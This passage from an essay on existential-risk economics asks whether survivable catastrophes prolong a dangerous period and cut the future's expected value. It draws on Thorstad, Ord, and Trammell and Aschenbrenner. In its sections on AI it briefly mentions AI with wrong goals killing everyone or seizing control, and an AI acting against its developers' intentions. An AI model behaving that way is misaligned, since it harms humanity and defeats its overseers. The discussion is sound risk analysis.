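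Alexandrie and Eden also show how extreme the results become if such effects do last. They imagine a donor who pays for bed nets against malaria and gives each person saved an average share of the world's capital, at a total cost of about $45,000 a life. If that permanently enlarged the population, and if humanity could expect 10^24 future lives, every $100 would add about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill had earlier estimated 200 million for the same amount spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take their figure literally. They use it to show that something other than preventing extinction could have an equally lasting effect.

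A forum summary of the later book version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, includes a good objection to the model. Governments usually can't buy protection against pandemics of only one size, because better vaccines and disease monitoring reduce the chance of mild, terrible and extinction-level pandemics together. If so, money for preventing extinction and money for preventing Case A often pay for the same things, and the difference between their ratios matters less.

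### Doubts about the numbers

According to Arepo, the "least controversial" consequence of the 2025 essay is that longtermists should work on survivable catastrophes almost as urgently as on extinction. Michael Dickens disputed this in the comments on *Fruit picking as an existential risk*. He pointed out that expressing the loss from a catastrophe in units of extinction doesn't show that the loss is large, and he thought it probably wasn't. He also doubted that other catastrophes could outweigh the risk from AI, and wanted to see which assumptions would lead to that conclusion.

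Arepo replied with a rough calculation. If the yearly chance of a non-extinction catastrophe is 1–2%, the chance over the next ten to twenty years is about 20–35%. If such a catastrophe would lower humanity's chance of flourishing by a tenth, the expected loss is 2–3.5% of the future. Arepo placed this between the more cautious and the most pessimistic estimates of the risk from AI.

But the essay also considers much lower yearly risks, including 0.1%. At that rate, the chance over twenty years is 2% and the expected loss is only 0.2%. Dickens therefore seems right that the conclusion depends on the numbers. He still wanted more work on the subject, because a problem with only a 10% chance of being the more important one can deserve the next dollar if nobody is funding it.

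Vasco Grilo disagrees more fundamentally. In a discussion of the calculators, he put the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about six in a trillion, and he gave even lower figures for asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorism. He left out advanced AI. If these figures were right and extinction were the only danger, a century's delay would reduce the future's value by less than a billionth. Grilo also thought permanent collapse extremely unlikely. He saw little reason to worry about a setback, because it does its damage by exposing humanity to a second disaster, and he considered both events improbable.

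Grilo even doubts that human extinction would mean losing the whole future. If a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, he estimates only a 0.05% chance that no other intelligent species would evolve to replace it. He assumes that such a species would take 132 million years on average to evolve and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion. Arepo answered that the Earth might become unsuitable for intelligent life after 100–500 million years. By Grilo's method, that would raise the chance of no successor to between 2% and 47%. Arepo also suggested that human intelligence might have been an evolutionary accident, and distrusted any precise probability for an event with almost no precedent.

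In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo gives another reason to question using extinction as the unit of loss. Preventing extinction makes worthless futures less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make wonderful futures much more likely. He expects most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than extinction. If he is right, even a disaster that did a large fraction of the harm of extinction could do little long-term harm, because extinction itself would do much less harm than Arepo assumes.

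Grilo concludes that counting the lives a project saves is usually good enough. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give governments similar advice for a different reason. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts benefits to people alive today, already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes. An argument from the value of all future generations would "overshoot", because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk. Measuring the loss from Case A would not prevent this, because a fifth of an astronomically valuable future is still astronomically valuable.

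### The case for a simple rule

If the numbers are this uncertain, a simple rule might guide people better than a calculation. Bostrom proposed one called "maxipok", which *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) quotes as "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives people one aim to focus on, whereas someone who thinks everything is an existential risk could justify almost any project as a contribution to the distant future. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, and Arepo complains that people now treat it as more than that.

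Maxipok recommends preventing the pandemic in Case A, whether or not the pandemic is itself an existential catastrophe, because preventing it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 51% to 64%. People misapply the rule only if they shorten it to "prevent existential catastrophes" and then consider only events that count as existential catastrophes.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi make a more serious criticism, that avoiding existential catastrophe isn't the only way to improve the distant future. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5%. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it only 95%. Someone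 following maxipok would still choose the government, because maxipok counts only the 1% risk.

Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "Dichotomy" and examine several defences of it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually become close to the best possible. They reply that a dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another defence is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. They answer that badness seems to have no such limit, so some futures could still be far worse than others. They also think different groups may divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would make many intermediate futures possible. In Forethought's *Better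 Futures*, MacAskill suggests that there is more room to improve how well humanity does if it survives than to improve its chance of surviving.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended a weaker form of the older view. The commenter expected most permanent changes for the worse to leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. The commenter allowed for exceptions but thought that dividing futures into good and bad could still be accurate enough to guide many decisions.

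Whether Dichotomy is true makes little difference for prolonged danger, though. If every possible future is either wonderful or worthless, all that matters is the probability of a wonderful one. A disaster can lower that probability by 2%, 20% or 64%, so Dichotomy gives no reason to sort disasters into two kinds.

MacAskill and Assadi still use a threshold. They suggest that people who care about the distant future concentrate on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A decision that made Case A half a percentage point less likely would just qualify. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the category is meant to help people decide what deserves their attention, and it can include disasters that don't ruin humanity's prospects.

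## Whether the dangerous period exists and will end

A disaster can prolong the time of perils only if that period was going to end. In the formula for V(N), the loss from a setback is proportional to the difference in value between a safe future and a permanently dangerous one, so if there is no difference, a setback causes no loss. The table assumes a danger of 20% a century and a delay of one century, as in Case A, and gives values in centuries of human existence.

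| Dangerous centuries left | Later danger per century | Value of the future | Value lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 641 | 127 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.2 | 0.6 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 15.5 | 2.3 | 14.8% |

If the danger only halves, to 10%, the delay still removes 9% of the future's value, but the whole future is worth only about seven centuries. In the last row, twenty dangerous centuries remain. The share lost to the delay is three-quarters of the share lost when two remain, but the loss measured in centuries is about 55 times smaller.

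The share of expected value lost in a disaster can be large when the total loss is small, and vice versa. Definitions of existential catastrophe based on expected value use the share, but a donor choosing between preventing pandemics and relieving poverty needs to know the total.

### How high the danger is now

Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century is much higher than the figures some skilled forecasters give. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from subject experts and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters' answers imply a 0.9% chance that humanity will go extinct before 2100 from causes other than genetically engineered pandemics. If those causes were the only danger, a century's delay would remove about 1%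 of the future's value.

The estimates differ partly because Ord also counts permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. But anyone who trusts the superforecasters should think the present period is much less dangerous than Case A assumes, whatever happens afterwards.

### Reasons to expect an end

Shulman, who expects the danger to approach zero within a few centuries, gave seven reasons in a 2022 comment that the EA Forum entry on the time of perils reproduces:

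- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
- Local production will shorten supply chains, and industry will regrow after a disruption more easily as making things becomes more like copying information.
- Settlements in space will survive disruption elsewhere.
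- AI that shares human aims will block AI that doesn't.
- Technology will make policies stable. The same AI police systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman adds that the world will probably keep changing until it reaches some stable condition. This is plausible, and it is a reason to expect the danger to end. But extinction and permanent dictatorship are stable too, so the case that the danger will end well has to come from the other items on the list.

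Shulman was answering *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post that described eliminating natural risks through resilience as plausible but a fall in the total risk to zero as "not realistic". Most of Shulman's reasons deal with one source of danger each, but humanity is safe only if the protection covers every source, including weapons nobody has invented yet.

Thorstad argues that people who think the danger is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. Believers in a time of perils therefore need to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage the danger, and Thorstad examines three explanations.

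### Settling space

Sagan expected settlements on other worlds to end the danger, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other way to survive in the long term. Thorstad agrees that settlement would help against natural disasters, because an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and he puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand. Most of it comes from other human activities, especially engineered disease and AI with the wrong goals.

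A colony on Mars might do little to protect humanity from a superintelligent machine or a deadly pathogen. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists could hold off a machine that controlled all life on Earth, and he thinks people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet too. He also cites writers who think settlement would add to the danger by contributing to military conflict.

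Settling other stars would give better protection. If nothing can travel faster than light, people many light years away might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this but expects settlement to take many millennia, which is too long to wait if the present danger is high. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

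### Growing wiser

Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and compassion. He thinks that humanity as a whole could acquire them even if the average person did not. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why this should happen, or how it would reduce the danger so much and so quickly. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century. Thorstad finds that hope reasonable, but argues that a modest decline in prejudice won't achieve the 200-fold reduction needed to cut the danger from 20% a century to 0.1%.

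Thorstad tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues, including unity. A united humanity would protect everyone, whereas a single country mainly protects its own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, uniting with the rest makes the group it cares about only twenty times larger. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to such a country, far less than the hypothesis needs.

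This calculation is weaker than it looks. Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people, so the increase would be larger for every other nuclear power. The danger also may not fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. Rivals in an arms race may care a great deal and still be unable to stop, and unity could remove the reason for the race.

The other virtue is patience. Governments can appoint commissioners to protect future generations or hold citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have increased attention to climate change. But he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are, or make great sacrifices for people in the far future. That seems right, though extinction would kill the voters too, so they might pay for a good deal of protection out of self-interest.

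### Growing richer

Thorstad thinks the best argument is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It extends the "environmental Kuznets curve", the hypothesis that societies damage their environment as they become rich and then, past a high level of wealth, start to repair it. In Aschenbrenner's model, some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety. The danger at any time is:

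δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and k is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β sets how strongly safety work lowers it. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocated its workers optimally would therefore move more of them into safety. If consumption doesn't raise the danger much faster than safety work lowers it, the danger may rise for several centuries but eventually falls towards zero.

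This would also explain how a disaster could delay safety. The survivors of Case B would be poorer, so they would want food and electricity before protection from distant threats.

Thorstad's main objection is that consumption is the wrong cause of risk to model. Burning fuel to make goods does drive climate change, but biological weapons and AI become more dangerous as technology improves, even if people consume no more. Technology can't simply replace consumption in the equation. It is an input to production and also affects the safety sector, so Aschenbrenner's proofs may no longer hold.

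Safety work can also be dangerous. Moving more people into it won't stop a large asteroid unless they invent a way to deflect one. Ord and others think researching deflection would be a mistake, because mining companies or armies might use the technology and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

Finally, the result assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety. Each country benefits from safety work even when others do it, so each would rather leave it to them. Politicians facing an election also have little reason to spend money on the distant future. Aschenbrenner recognised that actual spending might fall short.

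These objections show that Aschenbrenner's proof doesn't settle the matter, but not that the danger will stay high. Thorstad finds the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", but to claim that the hypothesis is probably false, as he does, he also needs some reason to expect the danger to last. Predicting a danger of 20% a century for ever is bold too, because our species has survived about 3,000 centuries and could not have done so at anything like that level.

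### How short and how safe

Thorstad also calculates how strong the hypothesis must be. The table gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century.

| Later danger per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

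If fifty dangerous centuries remain, the safety of the later period makes no noticeable difference to the value of reducing existential risk. Even if the dangerous period is short, a later risk of 1% a century keeps that value below the value of two centuries. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low.

Case A needs less than this to remove a large share of the future's value. If the later danger is 0.1%, extending the dangerous period from two centuries to ten reduces the value in the table by more than four-fifths, but reduces the share lost in Case A only from 19.9% to 19.3%. Thorstad's table is therefore a better reason to doubt that the pandemic destroys an enormous amount of value than to doubt that it removes a fifth of whatever value the future holds.

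### Whether a small chance is enough

Some of Thorstad's critics reply that the time of perils need not be likely for preventing extinction to be immensely valuable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post responding to another of his papers, supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the danger close to zero, and a 10% chance that, after averting one extinction, humanity would survive long enough to do so. Together these assumptions make preventing extinction a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were sure to follow. But if the future might contain 10^52 people, a hundredth of its value is still immense.

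As calculated earlier, the pandemic in Case A removes 19% of the future's value for someone who gives 10% credence to the hopeful view that safety will follow two dangerous centuries, and 90% to permanent danger. If they give the hopeful view only 1%, the future is worth about 10.4 centuries, and the pandemic removes 1.3 of them, or 12%. If they give it 0.1%, the pandemic removes about 3%. But if the later danger on the hopeful view is 0.01%, the pandemic removes 12% even at 0.1% credence.

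Even considerable doubt that safety will come therefore does little to reduce the share lost, but it does reduce the total. With 1% credence in safety, the pandemic removes a hundredth of the 127 centuries it would remove if safety were certain.

One commenter on the post thought that this reply changes the case for reducing existential risk, because the argument no longer depends only on dangerous technology and a large future population, but also on a technology that could, in good hands, remove the danger from all the others. The commenter expected this added requirement to put off many people, including donors, and complained that almost nobody had produced serious estimates that account for it. Another commenter said that larger promised rewards are usually less likely to arrive, and saw no reason why astronomical ones should be an exception.

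*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum reply to Thorstad, avoids tiny probabilities by putting the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. A reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%. The answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement, but 0.5% seemed too low. The post also quotes Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

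The same post explains why a fixed rate of extinction can mislead. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, the average of almost nothing and 37%. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give 0.4%.

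This is a good reason to expect a longer future than Stern's rate implies, but it doesn't support the argument about setbacks. If the danger stays at 0.01% a year, humanity probably has a long future, but there is no time of perils for a pandemic to prolong.

### Other paths the danger could take

The danger might return after a quiet period. Muñoz Morán models this as two "great filters", periods of unusually high extinction risk with a safer era after each. He compares this with a single time of perils, a constant danger, and a danger that declines gradually towards some minimum. He values a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, assuming every future year is equally good. With his settings, the project is worth about 3.2 days of the world's present existence if there is one time of perils, 2.7 days if there are two filters, and between four and five hours if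 the danger is constant or declines gradually.

A second filter also makes little difference to the share lost in Case A. Suppose nearly all the future's value lies beyond a second filter that humanity has a 64% chance of surviving. The future is then worth only 64% as much, but the pandemic still removes about a fifth of it.

A setback can do as much damage when the danger declines gradually as when it declines suddenly. Suppose the danger starts at 20% a century and falls almost to zero as society advances. A pandemic that stops progress for a century then adds another century at 20%, which people have an 80% chance of surviving, so they lose about a fifth of their prospects. But if the danger is falling for reasons unrelated to progress, the pandemic doesn't delay the fall.

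Nobody has the data to choose between these paths. In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez used three kinds of model to estimate the chance that civilisation will collapse irrecoverably within 1,000 years. One modelled a time of perils, another had civilisation move at random between states while any of several risks could end it, and the third made the danger depend on how technological capabilities and governance developed. He fitted the models to forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the same tournament, but their median estimates still ranged from about 1% to about 49%.

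Those results are equivalent to constant dangers of about 0.1% and 6.5% a century. The choice of model accounted for almost all of the spread, which was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term risk mostly reflects its author's assumptions about how the danger changes over time. This applies equally to Shulman's near-zero risk and to a permanent 20%. We can't learn how dangerous the year 2500 will be from forecasts that stop at 2100.

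### If advanced AI ends the period soon

Advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad leaves this idea out because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, David Bernard describes a common version of it, which holds that the danger is high now mainly because people may build AI that pursues the wrong goals. If they succeed in building AI with the right goals, it will remove the other threats and help humanity settle space. If they fail, something, most likely the AI itself, will probably kill everyone or permanently limit what humanity can achieve.

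If that happens soon, other disasters have little time to prolong the danger. Suppose a pandemic like the one in Case A has a 10% chance of striking in any century, and that AI will settle the matter in ten years. The pandemic then has about a 1% chance of striking first, so the expected loss from it is around 0.2% of the future's value. Someone who expects AI to arrive that quickly has a good reason to worry about AI before pandemics.

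But early AI makes a prolonging disaster less likely, though not necessarily less harmful. A pandemic that killed two billion people next year could delay AI along with everything else. The survivors would then face more years of the danger that doesn't come from AI, which is between 6% and 7% a century on Ord's figures.

The claim also depends on a separate assumption, that AI will bring lasting safety if it doesn't bring disaster. In the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the present "epistemic regime" has the same chance of ending each year, most likely because civilisation collapses or because AI transforms the economy. The time of perils in the model ends with the regime, but a transformed economy may have dangers of its own. AI could make people richer without making them safer, or speed up the invention of weapons.

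Bernard breaks the AI version of the hypothesis into 18 premises, five of which concern lasting safety:

- Well-designed AI can deal with all the other existential risks.
- It can stop any badly designed AI that people build later.
- It keeps the right goals indefinitely.
- Nobody who would misuse it ever gains control of it.
- No unforeseen danger appears that it can't handle.

None of these is obvious. For instance, if engineered diseases remain easier to spread than to stop, safety may require more surveillance than people will accept. War between great powers may be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up arms races.

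Bernard thinks it is reasonable to have a low credence, perhaps below 1%, in the whole view. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. He warns that the premises are correlated and that some may not be necessary.

The argument about setbacks needs fewer than the 18 premises. Several of them, such as the premises that future animals won't suffer too much and that humanity won't meet aliens, support the claim that the future would be overwhelmingly valuable. A pandemic can remove a fifth of the future's value whether or not that value is astronomical. If each of the five premises about lasting safety has a 75% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 24%. At 50% each, it is 3%. The premises are probably correlated to some extent, so the true figures could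 be higher. Shulman's other routes to safety would also raise them.

If AI arrives and some of those five premises are false, later disasters can still prolong the danger. For example, several rival states might each control superintelligent AI and fight a war that destroyed the data centres, the chip factories and most of the people who knew how to make AI safe. The survivors would have to rebuild the technology and face its risks again.

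## Whether danger grows with time or with each new technology

The calculations so far assume that every added century brings a full century's danger. That is true only of state risks, which build up over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom contrasts them with "step risks", which come from making a change. Other writers call these "transition risks".

Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, because two centuries with them are about twice as dangerous as one. The arrival of a powerful new technology poses a transition risk. If the first superintelligent AI has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, that chance may be the same whether people build it in 2040 or 2140. Bostrom compares a transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk.

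So if only half of the 20% danger in Case A is state risk, and the rest comes from changes that humanity must make sooner or later, the pandemic removes about 10% of the future's value instead of 20%.

One technology can be dangerous both when it is introduced and for as long as it exists. The first atomic bomb test was a transition that lasted seconds, but the nuclear arsenals that followed have been a danger ever since.

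### How the speed of progress affects total risk

The main formal treatment began as a draft by Aschenbrenner (2019), *Existential Risk and Growth*. The economist Philip Trammell later joined him. Their version answers Thorstad's main objection by making danger depend directly on technology instead of consumption. The equations below come from the December 2024 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024).

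In its simplest form, the danger at any moment, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the danger over all future time gives the total risk, X, and humanity's chance of avoiding a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X). If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, the time spent at each level is 1/Ȧ, so:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / Ȧ] dA

Humanity has to pass through every level of technology, including the dangerous ones, to reach safety, and it can change only how long it stays at each. The faster it progresses, the lower the total risk, as long as the danger eventually falls towards zero quickly enough that its sum over all future time is finite. If that sum is infinite, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary change of speed makes no difference.

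In this model, a society that slows down before the peak of danger still has to cross it, and bears extra danger while it waits. Many people find this hard to accept when the danger is still rising. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought the argument probably fails if the peak is high enough, but in this model the height matters only if people can stop short of the peak for ever or use the extra time to lower it.

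A disaster can affect technology in several ways, and the model treats them differently:

- If progress stalls, the added risk is the present danger multiplied by the length of the stall.
- If technology falls back and people have to regain it, the added risk is the danger of all the years they repeat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The danger was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century.
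- If technology dips briefly and then catches up with its old trend, nothing is delayed. The risk changes by δ(Ã) − δ(A) for as long as the dip lasts, where Ã is the reduced level. This lowers the total if the older technology was safer.

### Adding safety policy

To explain why advanced technology should become safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the idea from the earlier model that richer people will pay more for safety. They now let society choose a fraction x of its possible consumption to keep, and sacrifice the rest to reduce danger:

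C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

C is actual consumption and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α sets how strongly technology raises the danger, and β sets how strongly sacrifices lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and put all its gains from new technology into safety would see the danger fall.

Whether a society will choose to do enough depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people, but if γ is greater than 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, so a rich society gives up consumption readily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, under the best policy for a planner who discounts the future, humanity has some chance of lasting survival if γ is greater than 1 and none if it is 1 or less.

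They illustrate this with a simulation that starts in 1949. In it, the danger reaches about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

Under the same settings, freezing technology at today's level for 75 years would remove about 7% of humanity's chance of survival. Sending it back to its 1949 level, and letting people repeat the 75 years at the old pace, would remove about 4%. The return to 1949 does less harm to humanity's prospects, even though it sets technology back further, because the repeated years are less dangerous than the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the settings partly to make a clear illustration, so the comparison between the two losses is more useful than either figure.

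### When discovery itself is the danger

To represent transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the danger depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a frontier virology laboratory and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate as examples of danger that comes with each new technology. The exponent ζ describes how the danger per year changes when discoveries come faster. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer overall. If ζ is above 1, perhaps because many risky experiments are harder to manage at once than in sequence, slower progress is safer.

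Those results leave out policy. Once a society is making sacrifices for safety, and chooses them optimally, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of β and γ, that threshold is 5 instead of 1. The change is so large because a single precaution in the model protects against every danger present at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, since it costs the same however many laboratories are running experiments, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the equation overstates this advantage, and they conclude only that policy can change the answer.

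If all the danger comes from transitions to new technologies, the safest course is to stop progress permanently, since people then never carry out the later experiments. But almost nobody expects a disaster to do that, and a civilisation that resumes its research will still face those experiments.

In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that haste can increase transition risk, so the safest speed may be finite. But if there is any state risk, the safest speed is never zero.

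*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on the pace of AI development, gives a convenient way to keep the two risks apart. Let h(A) be the danger per month of living with technology at level A, and k(A) the danger of each further unit of progress. Then, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows, the total before any allowance for safety research is:

X = ∫ [h(A) / Ȧ + k(A)] dA

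Slower progress increases the part with h, and leaves the part with k exactly as it was.

### Three versions of Case B

The loss from the two-century setback in Case B depends on what happens to the weapons.

Suppose first that the failure destroys the factories, laboratories and expertise that make self-destruction possible. Man-made risk then stops accumulating, and the remaining risk is mainly natural. Ord puts natural risk at one in ten thousand a century, so two added centuries would reduce the future's value by about 0.02%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, which gives almost the same result.

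That is too hopeful if people reinvent the weapons within the 200 years. Repeating the eighty years since 1945 would then remove about 16%, as in the earlier example of the farmers.

Alternatively, progress may halt while the arsenals survive under much the same control as before. Two centuries with a 20% risk each would then cut humanity's chance of survival by 36%. This is the purest case of state risk, because humanity gets no closer to safety and remains just as able to destroy itself.

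Case B as originally described is worse still, because the danger doubles to 40% a century. This could happen if, for example, the disaster also weakened the institutions guarding the weapons. A failure of communications might cut leaders off from their commanders and from each other, and governments that can't keep the power on may not be able to pay guards or inspect laboratories.

| What the power failure does | Danger in the added time | Share lost |
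|---|---|---|
| Removes dangerous capabilities for the whole 200 years | 0.01% a century | 0.02% |
| Removes them for 120 years, after which people repeat the 80 years since 1945 | 0.01%, then 20% a century | 16% |
| Halts progress and leaves the weapons under the same control | 20% a century | 36% |
| Halts progress and weakens control of the weapons | 40% a century | 64% |

The first two rows apply only if the survivors recover, but a collapse deep enough to erase dangerous knowledge might also erase much of what they need to recover.

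### How much of the danger is state risk

The table assumes that the whole 20% is state risk. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) can be used to check this, because he gives a separate figure for each source of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

| Source | Ord's estimate | Main kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | State |
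| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 | Unclear |
| Other human causes | 1 in 50 | Unclear |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | Mostly transition |

The last column is a judgement about Ord's categories, which he does not sort this way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

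The clear state risks add up to about 0.3% a century, or roughly a fiftieth of Ord's one in six. How much of the rest is state risk depends on how one classifies the mixed and unclear sources. Engineered pandemics are a state risk once many people know how to make them, but much of Ord's figure for them presumably reflects biotechnology that doesn't exist yet. A disaster that stopped research would delay that technology, but it might not stop existing methods from spreading to more people.

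The next table shows what Case A and Case B would remove, depending on what counts as state risk. It combines the sources as if they were independent, except in the last row, which uses Ord's total.

| Counted as state risk | Danger per century | Case A | Case B, same control of weapons | Case B, danger doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
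| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 3.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 14% |
| The same, plus unforeseen and other human causes | 8.7% | 9% | 17% | 32% |
| Everything, including AI | 1 in 6 | 17% | 31% | 56% |

On Ord's figures, Case B removes half of the future's value only if the danger from AI also builds up with time. This seriously weakens the case for calling Case B an existential catastrophe. The loss would reach only 6% even if the danger in the first row increased tenfold instead of doubling. An increase larger than doubling is possible because weak institutions might make nuclear war far more likely.

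Ord has since changed his view of some of the risks, but this doesn't alter the picture much. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had increased the risk of nuclear war. If the nuclear figure were five times as high, the first row would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% a century.

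Bostrom also thought the state risks of the period before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. Kenzi Amodei disputed this in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, by appealing to the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from growing into a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. An AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread visibly through space, so some other danger would have to explain why we see no sign of such spreading. The argument gives some reason to worry about dangers missing from Ord's list, but it is weak evidence about the present century because the filter may be a step our ancestors have already passed, such as the origin of life.

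AI might belong partly with the state risks. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that an AI model is dangerous every month it is in use, because people keep having chances to misuse it and it keeps having chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds a separate danger, however quickly it happens. If Gan is right, a power failure that struck just after people built dangerous AI, but left the AI running, could be much worse than the same failure today.

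### Stagnation at a dangerous level

William MacAskill gives a less technical version of the argument about state risk in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will tire and fall, so the only safe course is to keep climbing to the top. If progress had stopped at the technology of the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels for lack of good alternatives. A future world might similarly get stuck after learning to make terrible pathogens but before learning to stop them.

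MacAskill worries mainly about a gradual slowdown. New ideas are becoming harder to find, and falling birth rates will eventually mean fewer people to look for them. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would have a similar effect all at once. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* observes that MacAskill treats nuclear war as survivable for civilisation but finds technological stagnation terrifying. These views are easier to reconcile if the war's worst long-term effect would be the stagnation that followed.

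In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, very slow growth can make a catastrophe certain, just as permanent stagnation does. With their simulation's settings, lasting survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

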